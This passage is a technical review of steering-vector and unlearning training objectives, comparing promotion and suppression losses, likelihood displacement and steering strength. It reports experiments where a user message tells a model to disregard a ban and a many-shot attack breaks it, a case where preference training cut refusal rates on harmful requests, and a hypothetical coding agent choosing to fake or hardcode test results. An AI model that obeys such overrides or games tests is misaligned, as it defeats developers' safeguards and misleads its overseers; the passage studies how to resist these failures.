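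Extra parameters helped with some models and concepts but not others. On the 2B model, LoRA did best in the test shown in the table, and on a second list of concepts, drawn from layer 20, both LoRA and LoReFT scored about 0.8 with RePS, against 0.606 for the vector. On the 9B model, the vector did best in the test shown, but on a list drawn from layer 31, LoReFT scored 0.759 with RePS, LoRA 0.633 and the vector 0.624. On both Gemma-3 models, the vector did best by a wide margin. LoRA and LoReFT changed four layers and were hard to tune. Searching properly for good LoReFT settings on the 27B model would have taken too many runs, so its low scores there are weak evidence of what the method can do.

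Wu and colleagues also tried RePS without its suppressing half. They rejected that version after testing it on a development set of only three concepts, and they give no scores for it. Bao and colleagues used only the promoting half for their preference-trained vectors, which still outscored their cross-entropy vectors.

### Suppressing a concept

To test suppression, Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to call for the concept, then subtracted the vector. In training, the suppressing half of RePS instead ablates the vector. They replaced the concept score with 2 minus that score, so a high overall score means a fluent, relevant answer without the concept.

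| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vector, cross-entropy | 1.211 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| vector, RePS | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| written instruction to avoid the concept | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |

The cross-entropy vector was trained without a suppression term, yet it suppressed slightly better than RePS on both Gemma-2 models. RePS did better on both Gemma-3 models, by about 0.1. A written instruction suppressed better than any of the vectors.

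The order changed when users tried to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues used 20 simple rules, such as answering only in Spanish or including hashtags, and suppressed the behaviour each rule describes. In the attack, the user's message told the model to disregard the ban. Each cell shows the score without the attack and then with it. The Gemma-2-9B vectors act at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
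|---|---|---|---|
| instruction before the user's message | 0.924 → 0.561 | 0.769 → 0.427 | 0.774 → 0.275 |
| instruction after the user's message | 1.220 → 0.320 | 0.815 → 0.171 | 0.815 → 0.135 |
| vector, cross-entropy | 1.198 → 0.873 | 1.041 → 0.728 | 0.969 → 0.700 |
| vector, RePS | 1.124 → 0.952 | 1.104 → 0.870 | 0.960 → 0.734 |

On the 27B model, the attack reduced the score of the instruction placed first by about two thirds and that of the RePS vector by about a quarter. Larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's, which probably explains why written bans did worse as models grew. On the Gemma-3 models, the vectors scored higher than prompting on these rules even without an attack, so the advantage of prompting in the previous test depends partly on what the developer wants to suppress. The vectors suppressed emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular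 language well, but did poorly on the passive voice and the past tense.

A second attack filled the prompt with up to 200 example exchanges that broke the ban. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector resisted it much better than an instruction at the start of the prompt and about as well as one at the end.

### When the desired text becomes less likely

A preference loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to write the desired text. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the desired completion from −20 to −25 and that of the undesired one from −18 to −40. The log-probability of the desired completion relative to the undesired one has risen by 17 nats, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.17. But the desired completion is now about 148 (e⁵) times less probable.

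Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other completions. The paper describes the effect as benign if those completions are as good as the desired one (for instance, paraphrases of it) and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when a model trains on a single prompt with single-token answers. In one set of experiments, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO followed a short round of cross-entropy training on the desired answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" gained the most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that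 rose.

This can happen because a steering vector at the end of the model can't adjust each logit independently. If it could, training would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave the others alone, so "No" could only become more probable. Instead, the preference loss pushes the vector along e_y − e_c, the difference between the two tokens' vectors, and this changes the logit of every token whose vector has a component in that direction. Suppose each token vector has only two numbers and training produces the steering vector (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1).

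| Token | Token's vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (desired) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| "Never" (undesired) | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | under 1% |
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

"No" gains 2 nats of log-probability relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But the two words have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including the negative meaning. The remaining direction points towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which training can change both the token vectors and the model's final activations.

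For longer completions, similarity between the activations matters as well. Let H_y be the sum of the model's final activations over the tokens of the desired completion, and H_c the same sum for the undesired one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by

H_y · H_c − H_y · H_y,

which they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. They ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the desired completions lost, and in the groups with the lowest scores they gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one completion into the other did not predict the effect. Pairs whose undesired completion is the longer one tend to score high, because activations usually point in broadly similar directions and a longer text adds more of them to the sum.

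The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each harmful request in a set and trained models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were trained to prefer one refusal over another. Although the training was meant only to make the models refuse, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

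Other groups have also seen desired completions lose probability outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both desired and undesired completions become markedly less probable on test prompts. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several earlier studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance in maths and reasoning. Only a few answers to such problems are correct, so the probability that completions lose is likely to move to wrong answers.

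Some results described as displacement are weaker than the term suggests. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the desired answers rose, then fell back to about +2, while that of the undesired answers dropped to −25. Because their reward was still positive, the desired answers remained more probable than under the reference model. They had lost part of an earlier gain, which is a milder problem than the one in the refusal experiment.

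All these studies trained model weights. It is unclear how often displacement affects steering vectors, because Cao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues scored the text that steered models wrote rather than changes in the probabilities of the desired completions. The two-number example suggests that displacement can affect steering vectors. Recording the log-probabilities of both completions during training would show whether it does.

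### Remedies

One remedy is to filter the preference pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. For steering, this favours pairs that differ in the behaviour itself, such as a refusal and a compliant answer, over pairs of refusals where one is slightly better.

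*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs need not be discarded. It trains on them using a curriculum based on difficulty and reports better results on Llama-3-8B than two methods that change the loss to counter displacement.

One of those methods adds the cross-entropy loss of the desired completion to the DPO loss. In the example above, the DPO loss fell by 0.53 while the cross-entropy rose by 5, so a cross-entropy weight of just over 0.1 is enough to make the total rise. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term kept the refusal rate from dropping but raised it less than filtering did.

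A different approach changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that this penalty must meet to prevent displacement, and proposes a loss that meets it. The loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The paper proves that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient, and most tests used one model and one dataset. *ACPO* instead limits how far training can lower the probability of desired answers, so that most of the change falls on the undesired ones.

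β⁺ gives RePS partial protection. If the two texts are equally long and β⁺ is 200, a one-nat drop in the desired text's log-probability cancels the benefit of a 200-nat drop in the undesired text's. But in the example with log-probabilities of −20 and −18, β⁺ is 2, and the promoting half of the loss would still fall. The protection is therefore weakest when the two completions start out about equally probable.

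The squared hinge that Meek and colleagues used avoids the trade because it gives each completion its own target. In the same example, the term for the desired completion would rise from (20 − 5)² = 225 to (25 − 5)² = 400. If the undesired completion has ten equally probable tokens, its unlikelihood loss is 1.8 nats before the change. That is already below the target of 5, so making the undesired completion less probable would not reduce the loss.

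## Why does strong steering spoil the text, and can the training objective prevent it?

A vector that changes a model's behaviour at one strength can ruin the model's text at a higher strength, as Meek and colleagues' vector began to do on writing requests. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the wanted and unwanted effects separately, then introduces SPLIT, a training objective designed to improve the balance between them.

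### Two measures from one pair of completions

Both measures use two opposite completions of the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, the desired completion y might praise the food and the undesired completion c might call it terrible. Let L_y and L_c be their cross-entropy losses, and let P be the sum of their probabilities, p(y | x) + p(c | x). Then

- preference log-odds = log [p(y | x) / p(c | x)] = L_c − L_y
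- utility log-odds = log [P / (1 − P)]

Preference log-odds show which of the two completions the model favours, and utility log-odds are meant to show whether it still does the task properly, whichever side it takes. Xu and colleagues assume that each completion's probability is the chance of doing the task properly times the chance of taking that completion's side. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels the chance of doing the task properly. Adding them gives that chance, because the chances of the two sides add up to one.

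Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and steering should turn "no" into "yes". The probabilities in the table are made up.

| Steering | "yes" (desired) | "no" (undesired) | Anything else | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | 1.39 |
| moderate | 64% | 16% | 20% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| strong | 18% | 2% | 80% | 2.20 | −1.39 |

Strong steering gives the highest preference log-odds, yet "yes" is less probable than it was without steering, a case of likelihood displacement.

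The utility measure makes sense here because "yes" and "no" are the only valid answers, but a restaurant review has countless valid versions. If a review has 20 tokens with a probability of 60% each, its total probability is about 0.004%. With two such reviews as references, the utility log-odds are −9.5, as if the model failed at the task more than 99.99% of the time, even if every review it writes is good. The absolute value is therefore uninformative, and changes in it are ambiguous too. If steering makes the model write equally good praise in different words, both reference reviews become less probable and utility appears to fall.

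The measure also depends mostly on whichever completion is more probable. When the preference log-odds are 4, the undesired completion makes up less than 2% of P. A fall in utility at high steering strengths then mainly means that the desired completion has become less probable.

For completions of different lengths, Xu and colleagues optionally use the average loss per token instead of the total. P can then exceed 1, which leaves the utility log-odds undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. For example, two completions whose tokens typically have a probability of 60% would give P = 1.2.

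### How preference and utility change with strength

Xu and colleagues computed both measures for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B over a range of steering factors. The completions came from a test of psychopathic traits, a set of questions about seeking power, and ten AxBench concepts. They compared difference-in-means vectors with steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to one weight matrix, each of these three trained with cross-entropy or RePS. Every intervention adds a change to a layer's output, multiplied by the steering factor s.

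The curves had similar shapes for all of them. Preference log-odds rose almost linearly with s near zero, then bent and flattened. Utility log-odds peaked near zero, fell in both directions and eventually levelled off. The peak was not always exactly at zero, so a little steering sometimes raised utility. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other measures, in which the effect of steering levels off as strength increases, while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse.

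### Do the activations leave their usual region?

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to activations that the later layers cannot process properly. On ordinary text, a model's activations probably occupy only a small region of the space of possible vectors. Researchers call this region the activation manifold, and the later layers learned to work with activations from it. Adding s · v moves an activation in a straight line, so a small step may keep it close to the manifold, but a large one takes it outside.

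To turn this idea into formulas, Xu and colleagues use a function D(s), between 0 and 1, for how well the later layers can still decode the steered activations:

- preference log-odds = (αs + β) · D(s) + b
- utility log-odds = β′ · D(s) + b′
- D(s) = (1 + (s − s₀)² / w)^(−k)

Here s₀ is the factor at which decoding works best, w sets how wide the safe range is, and k sets how fast decoding gets worse outside it. All three have separate values for positive and negative steering. Near s₀, D is close to one and preference grows linearly at the rate α. Utility has no αs term, on the assumption that a concept's vector barely points in the direction that represents doing the task well.

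The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the utility formula eight, enough to fit many smooth curves. The preference formula also doesn't firmly predict the flattening. For large s, the product αs · D(s) scales as s^(1 − 2k), so it levels off permanently only if k is exactly one half. Preference eventually falls back if k is larger and keeps rising if k is smaller.

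A harder test is to fit the curves on training examples and apply them unchanged to test examples. For vectors on AxBench, R² was still 0.97 to 0.99 for utility but only 0.65 to 0.80 for preference. For direct weight changes trained with cross-entropy, the preference fit on AxBench fell to −4.3 on Gemma and −12.0 on Qwen. A negative R² means the formula did worse than predicting the average. Part of this failure may be noise, because there were only eight test examples per concept.

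The fits also don't establish the cause, because they infer D from the curves rather than measuring how far the activations moved from their usual region. They also allow preference and utility to each have a different D, though the two should share the same D if the same damaged activations cause both effects.

Moving the steered activations back is a more direct test, and better evidence than a good curve fit, because it changes the suspected cause itself. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does this in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into typical examples of its training data, in this case activations. After steering, the diffusion model is used to make the activations more typical in a way meant to preserve their meaning. This improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and keeping the text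 fluent.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tried to keep the activations within the region they normally occupy. It steered a model's predictions to match a distribution with a chosen mean. Moving the activations in a straight line produced predictions far from any distribution of the intended kind, but moving them along the curve where the model's own activations lay kept the predictions much closer to the target.

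An architecture can also filter out unusual activations. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so they can discard much of what steering adds unintentionally. As steering strength increased, this transformer lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary one, and its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary one. However, the paper presents unusual activations only as a possible cause of the damage, and the two architectures may differ in other relevant ways. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors also fit this explanation, since they are not added to most activations and did less damage to arithmetic.

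### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of strength without assuming that activations usually lie in a particular region. The derivation uses a much simplified model, in which each context has a single activation and one matrix turns it into logits. It assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, that each token belongs to exactly one concept, and that each context contains tokens from only one concept.

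They steer this model with a difference-in-means vector. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts with the target concept minus its average after contexts without it. Adding s · v then raises the token's logit by s · M(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and that softmax cancels. The steered probability is therefore

p_s(z) = p(z) · exp(s · M(z)) / Z,

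where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows what this does to three tokens when the target concept is joy and M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "the".

| Steering factor | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | Concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% | over 99% |

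A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. Steering raises that average, so "happy" gains at first, peaks at about 32% when s is 2.25, and then falls as "ecstatic" gains. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, but the process that raises it also makes the text monotonous, and at the top of the curve the model writes little except "ecstatic".

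The theory also predicts how steering affects cross-entropy on the training data. For a small steering factor s, cross-entropy increases by s²/2 times the variance of M over the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small s should therefore quadruple the increase. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall. This follows largely from the assumption of perfect training, because a model that already matches its data exactly can only be changed to fit it less well. Real models are imperfect, so the small gains in utility that Xu and colleagues sometimes saw don't contradict the theorem.

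Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering factor grows without bound in real transformers, the logits come to depend only on the steering vector, so the model makes the same predictions whatever the prompt. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, which limits the amount the layer adds however long the vector becomes. The rescaling before the final logits then shrinks the rest of the stream. For example, suppose the vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream, and their sum is rescaled to the rest's original length. The rest keeps 71% of that length if the vector is equally long, and 10% if the vector is ten times as long.

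This limit explains why Xu and colleagues' curves flatten for steering vectors. Once the logits stop changing, so do the losses on both completions and the preference and utility log-odds. The limit also applies to any nonzero vector added at every position, however it was trained, so no training objective can protect the text at every strength. At best, training can find a vector that has the wanted effect before the damage becomes serious. The strength needed for that effect may be close to the strength that causes serious damage, because *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* found that effective steering vectors often need to be about as long as the activations, or longer.

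Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with nine million parameters to Qwen 3 with eight billion. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. As predicted, every model's cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose in a U-shape around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths.

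The results for concept probability were less regular. For 12 prompts at each strength, another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present in 32 sampled completions. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but some dipped, especially for harder concepts such as lying and for vectors in early layers. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens. In another case, steering towards evil first produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the resulting early rise in concept probability. Under the original prompt, the judge counted any related word, even in a meaningless sentence, so a high concept probability in these tests doesn't mean that the text was readable.

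The simplified model also predicts that the tokens with the largest M dominate at high strengths. This generally held when the vector was added at the final layer, but not at intermediate layers. The formula for p_s is therefore a good guide to steering at the final layer, but at intermediate layers only the general shapes it predicts still hold.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the steering strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching lower strengths for the one that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. This narrows the search, but the best strength can differ from prompt to prompt.

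### What SPLIT trains

SPLIT tries to improve the vector itself. Its loss is

λ_y L_y + λ_c L_c + γ · max(0, θ − (L_c − L_y)).

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy on both completions, including the undesired one. They are meant to preserve utility by keeping the pair's total probability high. The last term, the margin loss from Click weighted by γ, raises the preference log-odds until they reach θ.

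Below that margin, the loss equals

(λ_y + γ) · L_y + (λ_c − γ) · L_c + γθ.

Whether SPLIT suppresses the undesired completion therefore depends on γ. The table shows the weights when λ_y and λ_c are both 1.

| Situation | Weight on L_y | Weight on L_c | Undesired completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| below the margin, γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | promoted, but less than the desired one |
| below the margin, γ = 1 | 2 | 0 | ignored |
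| below the margin, γ = 3 | 4 | −2 | suppressed |
| margin reached, any γ | 1 | 1 | promoted |

Training makes the undesired completion less probable in absolute terms only if γ is larger than λ_c, and only until the preference log-odds reach θ. After that, training promotes both completions. Xu and colleagues give no values for the λs, γ or θ, so it is unclear whether their experiments ever suppressed the undesired completion in this sense.

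The cross-entropy terms offer some protection against likelihood displacement. With γ = 3, a one-nat drop in the log-probability of the desired completion cancels the benefit of a two-nat drop in that of the undesired one. With the margin loss alone, it would cancel the benefit of only a one-nat drop. But no term in SPLIT measures how far the activations have moved. If unusual activations cause the damage, SPLIT can limit them only indirectly, through the probabilities of the two completions.

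### Results for SPLIT

The table shows overall AxBench scores. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.495 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.471.

| Intervention | Model | Cross-entropy | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vector | Gemma-2-9B | 1.4487 | 1.5550 | 1.6475 |
| vector | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5800 | 1.6412 | 1.6500 |
| LoRA | Gemma-2-9B | 1.5188 | 1.6525 | 1.6412 |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3175 | 1.4013 | 1.6362 |
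| direct weight change | Gemma-2-9B | 1.4538 | 1.6362 | 1.6225 |
| direct weight change | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1287 | 1.4163 | 1.4325 |

SPLIT beat cross-entropy in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.32. It beat RePS in four and lost in two, both on Gemma. Each score averages 80 answers, eight for each of ten concepts, so one answer dropping from 2 to 0 would lower it by 0.025. Four of the six differences between SPLIT and RePS are smaller than that. The other two are 0.09 for the Gemma vector and 0.23 for LoRA on Qwen. These results support SPLIT over plain cross-entropy, but give little evidence on whether it is generally better than RePS.

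In the two cases where RePS led, SPLIT had the higher score for the concept alone. With direct weight changes, for example, SPLIT scored 1.85 on the concept and RePS scored 1.78. SPLIT seems to have lost instruction-following or fluency in exchange, which is the trade-off it was designed to soften, but the paper doesn't report those two scores separately.

The scores are also much higher than those in Wu and colleagues' tests, where a RePS vector at the same layer of Gemma-2-9B reached only 0.892. Xu and colleagues used ten concepts instead of 500 and took their training and test instructions from the same small set, so the results are not comparable.

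On the power-seeking questions, SPLIT had the highest rating for every intervention on both models, but with vectors it led RePS by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. On the psychopathy test, its accuracy was at least 98%, and no other method did better. That test leaves little room for improvement, since vectors trained with plain cross-entropy already reached 97% on both models. Neither test measures the quality of the text.

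Xu and colleagues also trained vectors on Gemma with a DPO loss modelled on BiPO. These reached 99% on the psychopathy test but hardly changed what the model wrote. The power-seeking rating rose only from 1.87 to 1.93, and the overall AxBench score from 0.495 to 0.631. Making the desired answer more probable than the undesired one may be enough for a classification test, but the model will write the desired text only if that text also becomes probable compared with everything else it could write.

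## Is training on both sides better than training on one?

A clean test would train the same intervention on the same examples for promotion only, for suppression only, and for both. It would then choose each version's strength by the same search and compare how often the model misbehaves and how good its text is. Each version's learning rate also needs separate tuning, because training on a combined loss often takes larger steps than training on either part alone.

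The main steering experiments don't isolate the effect of training on both sides. RePS and SPLIT mostly beat cross-entropy, but they also change how much weight each text gets, and neither comparison includes a vector trained only to suppress undesired outputs. Bao and colleagues trained with the promoting half of RePS alone, while Meek and colleagues trained only with both losses together.

### Where the probability goes

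Suppose the coding agent's next token is "fake" with probability 50%, "hardcode" with 40%, "submit" with 9% and something else with 1%. Both "fake" and "hardcode" begin a hack, but the developer listed only "fake" as undesired. The table shows these made-up probabilities after one gradient step of size 1, using unlikelihood for suppression and cross-entropy for promotion.

| Training step | "fake" | "hardcode" | "submit" | Other |
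|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| suppress "fake" | 30% | 59% | 10% | 1% |
| promote "submit" | 38% | 33% | 28% | 1% |
| both | 22% | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| promote "submit", step twice as long | 20% | 19% | 60% | 1% |

Suppression lowers "fake" by 20 percentage points, and 19 of those points go to the other hack. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) calls this the squeeze effect, in which the leading alternative gains the most. A developer who trains only for suppression cannot choose that alternative.

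Promotion makes both hacks less likely, including the one the developer didn't list. But it lowers the probability of "fake" only as a by-product, and it also makes acceptable alternatives less likely. *F-GRPO* (2026) derives this effect for reinforcement learning, where training can raise the total probability of correct answers while lowering the probability of correct answers the model didn't sample. Promoting six stock sentences could similarly make an agent's other honest sentences less likely.

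These are the main reasons to train on both sides, but the last row of the table weakens them. As in the earlier three-token example, promotion alone with a longer step does better than the combination, so suppression matters mainly at positions that no desired completion reaches.

### The case for one side

Training only to promote desired outputs doesn't require undesired examples, which can be expensive to collect, as Meek and colleagues' hacking sentences were. Training on both sides also adds settings to tune, such as the weight on suppression or the loss at which suppression stops.

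A vector trained only to promote a concept can also suppress it when subtracted, as Wu and colleagues' cross-entropy vectors did. However, subtracting a vector that promotes honest submissions makes the agent less honest, so a developer who wants to suppress hacking by subtraction must first train a vector to promote hacking, which requires examples of hacks. Subtraction also works only to the extent that adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects.

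### One vector from one pair of descriptions

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) define separate losses for promotion and suppression and train on their sum, which they call mixed steering. They credit the idea to Dunefsky and Cohan. They work with vision-language models, which take an image along with the text prompt, and aim to suppress hallucination, here meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image.

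The method, OSGA, trains on a single example. Shi and colleagues had the model describe each of a set of images several times and picked the image whose descriptions varied most in how much they hallucinated. They used the model's good and bad descriptions of that image as the desired and undesired completions. In their example, the desired description mentions two giraffes on a green hillside, and the undesired one adds an adult ostrich.

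The objective is

[L⁺ + γ · D(v, a)] + [L⁻ + γ · D(v, a)],

where L⁺ is the cross-entropy loss of the desired description, L⁻ is the unlikelihood loss of the undesired one, and D(v, a) is the distance between the steering vector v and an anchor a. To compute the anchor, they have an image generator redraw the picture from the model's description, then subtract a multiple of the redrawn picture's embedding (its representation as a vector) from a multiple of the original's. The anchor should therefore point away from whatever the description got wrong. It keeps v in a sensible region, since one example leaves many vectors that would lower the loss.

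They add the finished vector to the image tokens at one layer, so this is a form of prompt-only steering. The table shows results for LLaVA-v1.5 on 500 images.

| Method | Sentences with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned | Recall of real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| separate anchor for each image, no training | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% |
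| OSGA, one trained vector | 28.8% | 7.7% | 77.3% |
| RLAIF-V, a fine-tuned model | 18.1% | 4.7% | 59.2% |

One vector nearly halved both hallucination rates on new images and lowered recall by about four points. Fine-tuning reduced hallucination further but made the model leave out many more real objects. On a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the average of the two hallucination rates fell only from 14.9% to 13.3%.

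None of the ablations separates promotion from suppression. The second row of the table removes the training and uses a fresh anchor for every image, so it shows that training helped but not which loss was responsible. The anchor is also a confound. Shi and colleagues suggest setting γ so that the anchor term is about as large as the loss it accompanies, which means that about half of the objective's value does not depend on either completion. A clean test would run all three versions both with and without the anchor.

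In one of their ablations, vectors trained on ten randomly chosen examples reduced hallucination about as much on average as the vector trained on the selected example, but recall was 67% rather than 78%. A model can hallucinate less by saying less, so a version trained only for suppression might look successful unless the test also measured recall.

The combined objective also doesn't prevent the model from learning to give the same answer to every question. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of overfitting happens easily on tasks with yes-or-no answers. If the single training example has "yes" as its desired answer and "no" as its undesired one, a vector that always produces "yes" satisfies both losses.

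### Scaling individual activations

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares promotion with suppression directly and concludes that promotion is consistently better. Its method, AUSteer, multiplies individual numbers ("units") in a model's activations by chosen factors rather than training a vector.

To find the units, they run the model on up to 1,000 pairs of texts, each pair containing the same question with a correct and an incorrect answer. For each unit, they count how often its activation is higher with the correct answer. The units with the most consistent differences in either direction get the highest scores, and the method rescales at most 100 of them. If a unit is higher for correct answers in a share r of the pairs, its activation x becomes

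x + α · r · x,

where α sets the strength. If it is usually higher for incorrect answers, the plus sign becomes a minus and r is the share of pairs in which that happens.

For the suppression test, Feng and colleagues shrank the activations of the units with the lowest scores. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B-Chat on three sets of questions. The first three rows are their comparison, and the last row comes from their main results.

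| Method | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 70.5% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
| suppression | 73.4% | 71.6% | 53.1% |
| promotion, units in feed-forward networks | 75.6% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| promotion, units in attention heads | 76.3% | 75.4% | 52.8% |

The large gap between promotion and suppression is on COPA, where promotion gained 12 points and suppression gained 0.8, or four questions out of 500. On WinoGrande, the two differ by two questions out of 1,267. If Feng and colleagues had used their attention-head version for the comparison, promotion would have gained less than half as much on COPA and done slightly worse than suppression on WinoGrande.

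The comparison is weak evidence about combined objectives because its two methods differ in more than direction. They act on different units and search over different strengths, and the suppression version shrinks units that hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than units that favour incorrect answers. The promotion version also suppresses units that favour incorrect answers. With α = 10, it multiplies a unit's activation by 1 − 9 = −8 if that activation is higher for incorrect answers in 90% of pairs. Both versions use correct and incorrect answers to choose their units, so neither relies on only one side of the data. No version minimises a loss on completions.

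Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for promotion, citing earlier findings that feed-forward networks build predictions mainly by promoting likely tokens rather than by ruling out unlikely ones. But these findings describe how an unsteered model computes, and they don't show that training for promotion gives better results.

### What happens when training only suppresses

Machine unlearning provides the most evidence about suppression alone. Ideally, a model that has forgotten certain material, such as private information, behaves like one that never saw it. A common test is TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the whole set, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

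TOFU has two main scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one trained from scratch without the forgotten authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. Model utility measures how well the model still answers other questions.

The simplest method is gradient ascent on the answers the model should forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which utility soon drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked after six gradient steps and then fell sharply. A developer could stop training at the peak, but its timing varied between cases with no clear pattern.

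Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is the DPO loss without a desired completion:

(2/β) · log(1 + [p(c | x) / p_ref(c | x)]^β),

where c is the answer to forget and p_ref is its probability under the original model. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

2 · p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer's probability falls below its original value. With β = 0.1, it is 0.2 after the log-probability has fallen by 22 nats and 0.02 after 46 nats. NPO therefore pushes at full strength on any text at first, whereas the push from unlikelihood training weakens as each token's absolute probability falls.

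Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic model, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The parameters therefore still drift under NPO, but much more slowly, which gives developers far more time to stop training.

### Adding text to keep

NPO worked best with a retain loss, the cross-entropy loss on questions and answers that the model should remember. When forgetting 10% of the authors, this combination was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. As they raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, utility improved, as expected, and so did forget quality. From 2 to 5, utility kept rising but forget quality fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form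 of a normal answer, so NPO can remove the facts without ruining the sentences around them.

Some promotion can thus make suppression more successful. But a retain loss promotes text only on prompts other than the suppressed ones, so the model's answers to the suppressed prompts can still be nonsense. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o mini to judge whether models' answers about forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, model utility was 0.64, no worse than before, but the answers about forgotten authors scored only 0.01 out of 1.

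Unlearning methods still train on both sides. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes practical methods as typically including a retain term, either a cross-entropy loss or a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses NPO with a retain loss for better performance, and *GRACE* (2026) also adds a retain loss to the standard methods it tests. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) pairs NPO with reinforcement learning on other tasks to restore the agent's abilities.

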